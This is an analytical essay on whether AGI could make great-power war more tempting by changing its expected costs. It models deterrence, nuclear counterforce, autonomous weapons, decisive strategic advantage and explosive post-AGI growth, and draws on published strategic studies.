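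A government's decisions will depend on the damage it expects, and official estimates may be too low. Stoutland and colleagues recall that a senior Pentagon official rejected the MIT study's findings and expected the country to recover within four years of even an all-out attack. According to Robock and colleagues, the American agency that models nuclear war for the Department of Defense still considers mainly blast and some fallout. If leaders rely on the agency's figures, they may greatly underestimate how destructive a war would be.

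### Ruin from other weapons

Fearon expects AGI to produce new weapons that, like nuclear weapons, can hurt a country without defeating its army, and says they would extend the situation in which each country's people are hostages to the other. Such weapons could also protect an AGI-armed state that has no nuclear arsenal.

An engineered pathogen might kill as many people as a nuclear war. Fearon worries less about governments using one than about individuals or small groups doing so, since a government would have trouble protecting its own people. A pathogen that infected only one nation would avoid this problem, but human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make it hard to design.

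If small groups could release a plague in peacetime, the danger would exist whether or not the two states fought. It would add to d only to the extent that war made a release more likely. War could well do that, because it would end any joint effort to control the technology. Fearon thinks the United States and China might cooperate on such control for the same reason that the superpowers once worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons.

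Autonomous weapons could give more states the power to retaliate. Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to attack military airfields, without first defeating the Russian army. A state with automated factories might threaten cities in a similar way. But it would need an enormous number of drones to do as much damage as one nuclear warhead, and a defender can shoot drones down.

Attacks on electricity and computing may matter more. Stoutland and colleagues note that the largest concentrations of data centres are in Virginia, Beijing and London, and that the growing use of electricity and AI makes economies more dependent on the power grid. If AGI did most of the work in a country, a long blackout would stop most of its production. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, says AI also raises the potential damage by leaving people less time to respond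 and making failures harder to repair.

AGI could have the opposite effect after the fighting ended. Machines that can design and build factories could presumably also rebuild them, provided enough of the machines and their power supply survived. If AGI shortened the fifty-year recovery in the table to ten years, d would fall from 30 to 8 percent and the tolerable shift would fall from 43 points to 9. Faster reconstruction would help the survivors, but it would also make states more willing to consider war.

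### What other states would gain

The formulas assume that two states divide everything between them. If there were several AGI-armed states, a war between two of them would help the others. If the United States and China destroyed many of each other's data centres, a third state might take the lead in AI without fighting, and it could then demand concessions from both.

Suppose that a share h of the prize would pass to third states after a war. The two that fought would lose this share as surely as if the war had destroyed it, so the tolerable shift becomes

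(d+h) / (1−d−h).

If war destroyed a tenth of the prize and handed another tenth to outsiders, the tolerable shift would rise from 11 points to 25.

Military planners seem to take this problem seriously. The National Academies committee assumed in its scenarios that each country would use only half of its nuclear weapons, so that it could keep the rest for defence against other countries.

The gain to third states matters most when a war destroys little, which is also when peace most needs extra support. After a large nuclear war there might be few winners anywhere. Even New Zealand, remote and without nuclear weapons, could face economic collapse if world trade and finance broke down, according to work that Stoutland and colleagues cite. The effect is also weaker when one side does nearly all the damage. A declining state that crippled its rival while suffering little damage itself might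 end up stronger relative to every other state. A third state that hopes to gain from a war also has less reason to help prevent it.

### Smaller wars beneath the nuclear threat

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1988 that the probability of a major war between nuclear states approaches zero. The most common objection is that this confidence may make smaller wars more likely, because if neither side will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to start a limited one. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested them. An article from the Modern War Institute includes the paradox among the Cold War ideas that remain useful for thinking about AI.

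A declining state that wants to stop a rival's progress in AI might attack only data centres or power stations rather than invade. The relevant d is then the average damage the declining state expects, allowing for the chance that the war escalates. Suppose the attack would destroy 1 percent of the prize if the war stayed limited and 80 percent if it became nuclear, and that escalation would not change either side's chance of winning. For peace to survive a 20-point shift in power, the declining state would have to put the chance of escalation at about 20 percent. For a 50-point shift, it would have to be about 41 percent. If the state put the chance at only 2 percent, peace could survive only a shift of less than 3 points, even though both countries had the means to destroy each other.

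So for the threat to work, a small war has to seem likely enough to become a ruinous one. The threat may fail because a government that answered the loss of a few data centres with nuclear weapons would be inviting its own destruction. Henry Kissinger argued similarly in 1957 that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible.

In Fearon's auction, a government can respond to a limited attack by raising the risk of disaster, without threatening certain destruction. It can put forces on alert, strike back with conventional weapons or, at the extreme, use a single nuclear weapon. Each step makes events more likely to get out of control, and the other side has to decide whether to match it. A threat to run a 10 percent risk of disaster is easier to believe than a threat to make disaster certain, and in the example above it would be enough to offset a shift of nearly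 10 points.

The reply is strongest when a state's survival is at stake. Fearon accepts that a state with better AI might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power, if the defender cared less about it. He also thinks that more accurate targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A declining state with a secure nuclear arsenal can therefore expect to keep its independence but may still lose other things it values. Whether war is worth fighting to prevent those losses depends on how much the state values what it would lose, and on whether its rival's lead in AI would affect only wealth and influence or come to threaten the state itself.

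Both governments also have to judge the risk of escalation in roughly the same way. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues that they may not. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous activity that mixes military and non-military pressure in peace and war, and it leaves more room for early escalation than Western doctrine does. Software built around one side's assumptions could misread a warning from the other, and leaders would have less time to notice the mistake. Zatsepina bases this on official documents and strategic writing, not on evidence of how such systems behave in a crisis. But such a mistake could keep the prospect of ruin from deterring an attack. For example, a declining state might attack a few of its rival's data centres because it put the chance of nuclear war at 2 percent, when the rival had already decided to treat their loss as a threat to its survival.

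## The view that AI will make war cheap and precise

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large lead in AI could let a state attack a nuclear-armed rival without suffering ruinous retaliation. To disarm the rival, the attacker would have to destroy almost all of its silos, mobile launchers and submarines before they could fire, and shoot down any missiles launched by the rest. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026), he argues that this is physically possible. States have never managed it because the satellites, missiles and interceptors would cost too much, but he expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

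### Cheaper weapons

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on a weapon. Suppose adding a nuclear missile to an arsenal costs $1 million, and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. A government that wants to protect itself from retaliation by buying interceptors must then outspend its rival ten to one. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stayed the same, that government could cancel each dollar of new missiles for ten cents.

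This example assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile. At equal prices, a rich state could win a spending race against a poor one, but the United States and China could probably match each other.

Pimpale's evidence for the forecast comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development, which is mostly engineers' work, makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending. Finance, legal work, sales and other administration take another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to production, which includes welding and materials as well as more office work. Even if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, these companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now.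 To cut their total spending to a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent.

Pimpale thinks AI could make specialised parts cheaper by reducing the cost of designing and testing them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. The savings on weapons should be larger, because defence contractors also pay for extra paperwork and for staff with security clearances.

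This reasoning suits small orders better than large ones. If a government bought 100,000 interceptors, the cost of design would be spread over so many units that it would hardly affect the price of each, with or without AI. Most of the cost would come from factories and launches. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale prices a fleet of that size in orbit at about $20 billion, or $200,000 per interceptor. He also calls mass production the main technical uncertainty, because it depends on practical knowledge that AI may not be able to supply. A twofold or threefold saving therefore looks well supported, while a tenfold saving looks possible but unproven.

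The ratio also reverses only if the rival's costs stay the same. If two AGI-armed states both made their weapons ten times cheaper, the missile would cost $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million, so missile defence would again be ten times more expensive than attack. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, and estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike. The lead would have to become much longer, which he thinks could happen once AI speeds up its own development. Meanwhile, the lagging state could use cheaper defences than extra missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a LessWrong post, suggests camouflage and decoy vehicles.

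### Fewer deaths

During the Cold War, even a perfect disarming strike would have killed millions of people. A 1986 study, which Pimpale cites, simulated an attack on American missile silos with 500-kiloton warheads. In the simulation, the explosions killed 100,000 to 200,000 people, and fallout killed another 2.2 to 14.9 million. Missiles of that era were inaccurate, so they needed powerful warheads. To crush a silo, those warheads had to explode at ground level, where they threw up the most radioactive dust.

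The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better accuracy has changed this. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its power, so a warhead that lands twice as close can be one-eighth as powerful and still destroy the same silo. According to Pimpale's account of their 2017 article, a missile that lands within 50 metres of its target half the time needs a 5-kiloton warhead. If that distance fell to 10 or 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press 2016), they wrote that accurate nuclear strikes could avoid nearly all fallout. Accuracy also makes a strike more likely to succeed. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their work, gives an American submarine-launched warhead about a 90 percent chance of destroying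 a hardened silo, compared with 9 percent in 1985.

Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, assuming 0.3-kiloton warheads on missiles more accurate than today's. Existing missiles with 50-metre accuracy have short or medium ranges.

Existing nuclear arsenals are far from this. According to *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* (von Hippel 2023), more than 98 percent of the warheads on American strategic ballistic missiles have fixed yields of between 90 and 455 kilotons. Crews can set some bombs and cruise missile warheads as low as 0.3 kilotons, but bombers and cruise missiles would arrive too late for a surprise attack on command posts.

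Von Hippel wants the United States to add low-yield settings to its warheads, but even low-yield weapons could kill many civilians if used against command posts, hundreds of which are in Russian and Chinese cities. He estimates that one 200-kiloton explosion over the Russian General Staff in Moscow would kill more than 250,000 civilians. A former weapons designer considered 10 kilotons enough for most targets that require a nuclear weapon, but the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was only somewhat larger, at 15 kilotons. An attacker could spare the cities by leaving the command posts alone, but then the people able to order retaliation would survive. A death toll in the tens of thousands is therefore plausible for an attack on remote silos, but much less plausible for an attack on everything a disarming strike would have to hit.

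Accuracy also does not help against a weapon the attacker cannot find. In letters published in 2018, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accepted that silos had become more vulnerable but pointed out that states also put nuclear weapons on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. Lieber and Press replied that many states keep their aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons can also destroy.

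Pimpale expects a lower death toll to weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. *Too Brutal for War* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), a survey experiment with Americans, partly supports him, since expected civilian deaths influenced people's answers more than any other factor. But people also cared what kind of weapon was used, even when the deaths and the chance of success were the same.

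Lower casualties in the target country do not protect the attacker if the strike fails. Suppose a disarming strike would destroy 1 percent of the prize if it worked and 80 percent if enough weapons survived for full retaliation. To keep the average loss to 2 percent, the attacker could accept only about a 1.3 percent chance of failure. A 10 percent chance would raise the average loss to about 9 percent. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's NIDS, describes the view of some analysts who, for this reason, expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly.

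### Robots and the costs that leaders face

Leaders may care less about how much a war harms their country than about how much it harms them personally, and they can lose their jobs when soldiers die. Ciara Sterbenz and Robert Trager note in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (2019) that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot. Machines that need no pilot at all would make much larger operations possible without such losses.

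Some evidence suggests that leaders value this protection. Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more technologically advanced forces. They argue that such forces carry less risk and give a president more control over how an operation looks. But their data cover only operations that went ahead, so we can't tell from them whether the same presidents would have stayed at peace without the technology.

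*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND 2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted to the RAND School of Public Policy in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country to study whether autonomous weapons make war more likely. In the model, they can do so by improving a state's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to attack the third country.

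The lower economic cost corresponds to a fall in d. Better prospects of success are dangerous mainly if they have not yet arrived or if they help only the side that strikes first. A lasting advantage that both sides already recognise only changes which deals they would accept. Political benefits resemble Powell's case of a faction that expects victory to keep it in office.

The dissertation also tested the political effect with a survey in Russia. Robots did not significantly change public support for military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, while moral arguments affected it most. One survey can miss a small effect, and the war in Ukraine may since have changed how Russians think about drones and casualties. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that voters will back almost any war once machines do the fighting.

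Russia's armed forces want unmanned systems to replace soldiers, not just assist them, partly to reduce losses, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. Public attitudes also differ between countries. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a survey experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues in which Chinese respondents were more favourable to autonomous weapons than Americans, Brazilians or Germans. Support for these weapons does not imply support for a war, though.

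### How cheap force changes threats and promises

A government gains from a successful bluff, so its rival has reason to doubt its threats. Sterbenz and Trager start from the standard condition that a state will carry out a threat if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what it wants, exceeds its cost of war. Suppose a state has an 80 percent chance of winning something worth 10, an expected gain of 8. If war would cost it 12, the threat is a bluff. If robots cut the cost to 2, it would carry out the threat, and a rival that knows this has reason to give way without a fight.

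But the same state now also has reason to threaten war over something worth only 3, which it would have left alone before. Sterbenz and Trager expect well-armed states to start more disputes with weak opponents over minor issues, and to lose some ways of showing which threats are serious. Moving troops to a border used to show resolve because it was expensive and put lives at risk, but moving drones is inexpensive and doesn't endanger soldiers. A very powerful state may then depend more on its reputation, and fight over something small to avoid looking weak.

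Amy Zegart, who surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017, argues that the low cost of drones can make a threat convincing, because a state can keep up a drone campaign for years (Stanford News, *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated*). Grieco and Hutto conclude that drones are poor tools for coercing terrorist groups, partly because they make it hard to reassure a group that complying will bring restraint (quoted by the Atlantic Council in *Grieco in International Politics*, 2021).

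A rising state also has to reassure other states that it will show restraint. That promise is harder to believe when the state would lose little by using force, which is the same reason its threats are easier to believe.

The dissertation advises the United States, as a protector of other states, to improve its chances of winning and lower the cost of mobilising, rather than lower the cost of fighting. The reasoning is presumably that an attacker will take a commitment more seriously if the protector can bring its forces to the scene quickly and cheaply.

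Robot soldiers reduce a state's losses most when its weaker opponent cannot hit back. Sterbenz and Trager argue that when two states can each do heavy damage to the other's territory, most of the losses in a war come from enemy attacks, which robot soldiers do little to reduce. Between nuclear-armed states, robots alone therefore reduce the losses from sending forces abroad, but a major war would still do heavy damage to both sides.

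### What nuclear states would do about it

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who builds AGI first. Like Fearon, they think if it survives, the winner of the AGI race could not conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, but could win conventional wars over places for which nobody would risk nuclear war. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

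If AGI could disable nuclear arsenals, the first state to have AGI could dictate terms to everyone else. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could do this. Nuclear warheads are simple devices by modern standards and have no network connection that a hacker could use, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be easier targets.

They are more confident that threatened governments would react. A president who feared assassination by drones could give more officers the authority to launch. A state could build a "dead hand", a system that fires its missiles automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. It could also hide a stockpile of warheads in a remote place and threaten to detonate them all, producing enough smoke to ruin the climate for everyone. Interceptors couldn't prevent this because the warheads would never leave the ground.

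Such measures would make war ruinous again, but they would also make peace more dangerous. Suppose they added a 1-in-500 chance each year of an accidental war that destroyed 80 percent of all later income. With a discount factor of 0.98, this risk would reduce the value of peace by about 7 percent, more than three times the loss from a deliberate war that destroyed 2 percent. A government that feared conquest might still adopt these measures.

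### Cheap for whom

If a war destroyed only 2 percent of the prize, the tolerable shift would be 0.02/0.98, or about two percentage points. Two evenly matched, patient states could not keep the peace once one expected its chance of winning to rise from 50 to 53 percent by next year. No intelligence agency can estimate the odds of winning a war that precisely, so governments could not tell whether a shift was above or below the limit.

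Spreading the shift over several years would do less to prevent war if war were less destructive. With a discount factor of 0.98, a rise from 50 to 60 percent would lead to war if it took seven years or less. If war destroyed a tenth of the prize, the same rise would not lead to war even if it happened in a single year.

Any advantage from striking first would also have to stay below two points. That condition is hard to meet with accurate weapons that can disable an opponent's forces at the start of a war. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn in *Introduction* that emerging technologies may achieve effects once possible only with nuclear weapons and so create incentives for pre-emption. The cost of staying armed further reduces the shift in power that peace could survive. If each year's preparations against the rival took 2 percent of the disputed income, peace could not survive any shift at all.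 Cheaper weapons could lower that cost if governments did not spend the savings on more weapons.

All these figures assume that war is cheap for both sides. The condition with one-off costs covers the case where only one side's costs fall. As before, the states are evenly matched, the discount factor is 0.98, and each side's costs are measured in years of the disputed income.

| Who can fight cheaply | Declining state's cost of war now | Rising state's cost of war later | Tolerable shift |
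|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11 points |
| Only the declining state, now | 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.5 points |
| Only the rising state, later | 2.5 | 0.25 | 6.6 points |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 points |

The condition does not include the losses that a war today would inflict on the rising state. A declining state that could wreck its rival's industry from a safe distance would have the same reason to attack however much damage it did, unless it cared about the victims or wanted to keep the industry. Precise weapons that spare enemy civilians therefore matter in this calculation mainly because they make an attack more acceptable to the attacker's own government and public.

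Once Pimpale's leading state had built its satellites and interceptors, it could fight with small losses and would be far more likely to win. If its chance of winning rose from 50 to 90 percent and a later war would cost it only a quarter of a year's income, an attack now would have to cost the lagging state about 19 years of disputed income to deter it. Few wars are that destructive, but a large nuclear war could be, and the leading state would still have its nuclear weapons while it built the new forces. The lagging state might therefore foresee its defeat and still find an attack too costly.

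The lagging country would then have to negotiate from weakness. Pimpale expects the leader to demand terms that reflect its future strength, so a treaty might look shockingly unfair to a country only slightly behind today. He also argues that a leader has no incentive to accept limits that benefit only its rival. The Washington Naval Treaty is a counterexample, because the United States signed it while pulling ahead, but only a partial one, because Britain accepted limits too.

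One of Pimpale's own proposals would help by making a later war more expensive for the leader. The leader could put military technology in escrow, such as its previous generation of missile designs or the weights of an AI model, for release to the other state if the leader broke the treaty. If this raised the leader's cost of a later war from a quarter of a year's income back to two and a half years, the tolerable shift in the third row of the table would return from 6.6 points to 11. The threat would work only if the lagging state could turn the released technology into working weapons before the leader could defeat it.

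## The view that the stakes will outgrow any cost of war

Pimpale's escrow would restrain a leader only if the leader still valued the deposit it could forfeit. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it might not. If powerful AI brings massive economic growth, sums that are very large by today's standards might come to seem trivial. A deposit worth a tenth of a year's output today would be worth only about a ten-thousandth once the economy had doubled ten times. The losses from a war could come to seem small in the same way, so a government might accept even a terrible war, especially if it expected to lose everything by staying at peace.

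### When the loser loses everything

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the worst case, in which the state with the advantage threatens another country's survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call a similar outcome a "strategic monopoly" on power.

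Such an advantage changes the bargaining more than the earlier formulas imply. Powell's condition assumes that a later war would destroy as much as a war today. Under that assumption, even a rising state certain to win would rather leave its rival a share d of the income than fight for all of it. A state with a decisive advantage could win a war that destroyed almost nothing, so it would have no reason to leave its rival anything. At best, the declining state could get all the disputed income until the advantage arrives and nothing afterwards.

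Suppose two states are evenly matched today, the discount factor is 0.98, and one of them will gain a decisive advantage next year. The other will be deterred from attacking now only if that war would destroy at least 96 percent of the prize. If the rising state's chance of winning climbed steadily to certainty over ten years, the figure would be 63 percent, and over twenty years about a third. If instead a war after the shift would be as destructive as a war now, destroying a third of the prize would be enough to deter an attack, even if the whole shift came in one year.

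Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating pace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union.

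*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal version of the contrast with the Cold War. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if what it would gain is worth more than

(I + (1−π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. With π at one-half and I at 10, raising D from 1,000 to 2,000 lifts this threshold from 1,020 to 2,020. Damage deters because a state that waits can expect to survive. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely, and the state that comes second gets almost nothing. The prospect of catastrophe therefore no longer gives either state a reason to wait.

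That model describes rushing to build AGI and applies less well to attacking a rival. A state that starts a nuclear war creates a danger that it could have avoided by waiting. The argument applies fully to war only if the state considers domination as bad as destruction.

### How sure the declining state would have to be

Patell and Guest build a model in which one state will gain a decisive advantage and the other must decide whether to attack first. They assume that domination would be worse for the second state than war. This makes an attack worthwhile if domination is certain, but they stress that a real government might not know whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether its rival is on course to get one, or whether the rival would use one to dominate it.

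These doubts can determine whether a state attacks. Suppose a patient state expects to keep its half of the prize if its rival shows restraint and to lose everything if the rival tramples it. If it has an even chance of winning a war, attacking now is better only if the chance of being trampled is greater than the share of the prize that war would destroy. If the state thinks each of Patell and Guest's three conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of being trampled is 12.5 percent, and the prospect of a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize would deter it. If it puts each condition at 80 percent, the chance rises to 51 percent, and the prospect of the same war would no longer deter it.

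There are good reasons to doubt the first condition. Patell and Guest say that a state would have to meet a demanding set of technical conditions to escape unacceptable retaliation from a nuclear power. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the guests argue that even if a strike destroyed 95 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal, the rest could do unacceptable damage to the United States. Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if AI spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the state leading its development would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

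The size of the lead also matters. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), very advanced AI might give a state a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals whose systems were only slightly behind. A declining state that stays close to the frontier therefore has less to fear, and an agreement that kept every member close to it would weaken the case for attacking.

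The third condition depends on the leader's intentions, which are hard to prove. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. Growth makes this harder, since the penalty may become trivial while the gain becomes enormous. They call this the power shift problem. Spending money early to show goodwill does not help, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Even a restrained government may change its mind once it has overwhelming power.

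One of their proposals would raise the penalty for attacking as the economy grew. The leader could place a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. More speculatively, the leader could deposit something that growth would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A state with overwhelming force might try to take its deposit back, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

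### Dominance through growth alone

A state might also gain a decisive advantage without a weapon that could disarm its rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading AI power could come to produce almost everything. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots let an economy turn its output into more labour, growth might speed up as the economy got larger. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then steadily increase its share.

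Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The main obstacle is that technology spreads. A leading state would want to sell its AI services abroad, where most factories are, and each sale would help other countries catch up. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

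*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a modelling study, describes 4,000 simulated contests between a leader and a follower. In 40 to 60 percent of them, depending on the assumptions, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Where AI sped up its own development, this took a median of about ten years and as little as three. The percentages are frequencies across the parameters tried, not real-world probabilities. The model also leaves out alliances and tracks only income, and an income gap matters less to a follower that keeps its nuclear weapons.

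Still, the simulations suggest why a declining state might feel pressure to act quickly. Weaker measures against the leader worked better early than stronger ones did later. When the gap came from accumulated investment, cutting the leader off from what it needed to advance and expand prevented runaway dominance in over 90 percent of cases, even if the follower waited until the leader earned five times as much. When AI was improving itself, cutting the leader off worked in only 12 percent of cases. A government that believed these results would want to act before it had good evidence that it needed to.

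### How much of the future a war destroys

The declining state also cares about how much future it has to lose. Suppose output stays flat and a government discounts the future at a rate r, so that at 5 percent it values next year's output about 5 percent less than this year's. All future output is then worth 1/r years of output today. A war that costs ten years of output in total destroys a share 10r of that value. The table uses the basic formula for the tolerable shift, d/(1−d).

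| Discount rate | Value of all future output | Share destroyed by a war costing ten years of output | Tolerable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 50% | Any |
| 1% | 100 years | 10% | 11 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1% | 1 point |

The war does the same damage in every row, but a government that cares about the next thousand years has more reason to start it than one that cares about the next twenty.

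Steady growth has the same effect as greater patience. If output grows at a rate g below the discount rate r, the future is worth 1/(r−g) years of current output. A government that discounts at 5 percent in an economy growing at 4 percent values the future as much as one that discounts at 1 percent in an economy with no growth. If growth permanently matched or exceeded the discount rate, the value of the future would be infinite, and any fixed cost would be negligible by comparison.

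Some experimental evidence supports this effect of patience. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, modelled rivals who could not write complete contracts about their future dealings. In their model, open conflict became more likely as the future became more important, and a laboratory test confirmed this prediction. But the participants were not risking their lives, so the result supports the logic of the argument more than its application to nuclear war.

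The table also assumes that the winner keeps its advantage forever. As Patell and Guest observe, a declining state might instead expect to catch up. A long horizon makes war more attractive only if the shift in power lasts as long as the horizon does. Suppose the state now receives half of the disputed output and expects a rival to take all of it for ten years before the two become equal again. Ignoring discounting, it would lose five years' worth of the disputed output. If its share of the cost of a war were the same, it would gain nothing by fighting, however much it cared about the distant future.

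### How quickly an automated economy could rebuild

A fixed cost of ten years' output is a poor description of a war that wrecks an economy while it is growing fast. Such a war also sets back growth, but the faster the economy grows, the sooner it returns to its old size. If output is proportional to capital and doubles every T years, losing a share f of the capital sets the economy back by

T · log₂(1/(1−f)) years.

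Capital must double once to recover from a loss of half, and about 3.3 times to recover from a loss of 90 percent, because the remaining tenth must grow tenfold.

| Share of capital lost | Output doubles every year | Every 20 months | Every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 25 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 83 years |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 11 years | 166 years |

Several recent estimates fall near the left of this table. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, he replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the resulting economy could reproduce itself with the production methods of 2017. Output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If people consumed half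 of what the machines made, output would double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about one year for fully autonomous factories that use current physical technology.

Binder does not expect such growth to begin as soon as AGI arrives. The existing economy has few autonomous robots, and the machines needed to build them are scarce, so he expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. If output also took four years, losing 90 percent of capital would set the economy back about 13 years. A declining state has most reason to attack in this early period, before its rival has pulled ahead, so a preventive war would probably come while rebuilding was still slow.

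Even later growth may not be that fast. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's calculations show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and similarly found explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much.

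Robot production still has far to grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a number that was doubling every six months. They made 570,000 robotic arms, but that number was doubling only every eight years. We can't infer much from either trend about an economy in which AGI runs the factories. A doubling time of one or two years is best treated as a rate such an economy might eventually achieve.

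### What a short setback is worth

Losing 90 percent of an economy does lasting damage even if the economy regains its prewar size in 3.3 years. If output would have doubled every year forever, the damaged economy is still ten times smaller in every later year than it would have been without the war, so the war destroys 90 percent of all future output.

The setback becomes a small loss only if growth eventually levels off, for instance because the economy runs out of energy or raw materials. The war then only delays the point at which output reaches its limit. If nearly all the value comes after that point, a delay of L years destroys a share 1 − e^(−rL) of it, where r is the discount rate, and the tolerable shift is e^(rL) − 1. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a delay of 3.3 years gives a tolerable shift of about 7 points, and a delay of 83 years would make any shift tolerable. At 0.1 percent,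 the same delays give tolerable shifts of about 0.3 and 9 points.

Third states would still gain from such a war, however quickly the warring states rebuilt. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A commenter quoted in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* describes a case where war with Russia largely destroys the economies of the NATO countries and leaves China to dominate the world as powerful AGI arrives. Fast growth makes the war's losses smaller relative to what the distant future offers, but it could also let a third state control that future.

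Fast rebuilding also limits what an attack can achieve. If a rival's output doubled every year, a declining state that destroyed 90 percent of the rival's capital without conquering it would gain only 3.3 years to pull ahead. A government that expected to have to attack again every few years would have to weigh the damage from all those wars.

### Stakes beyond Earth

The largest stakes in this debate are in space. According to Forethought, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country could capture all of the sun's energy, and raw materials did not run short, output might rise about a billionfold. That is roughly thirty doublings, which would take thirty years at one doubling a year, or 750 years at one every 25 years.

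Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Forethought argues that without new resources to claim, a leading country would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. They could not catch up if the leader had used its advantage to occupy most of the solar system. A declining state could then no longer expect to recover after ten bad years. It is unclear, though, whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources beyond Earth, particularly if others tried to stop it.

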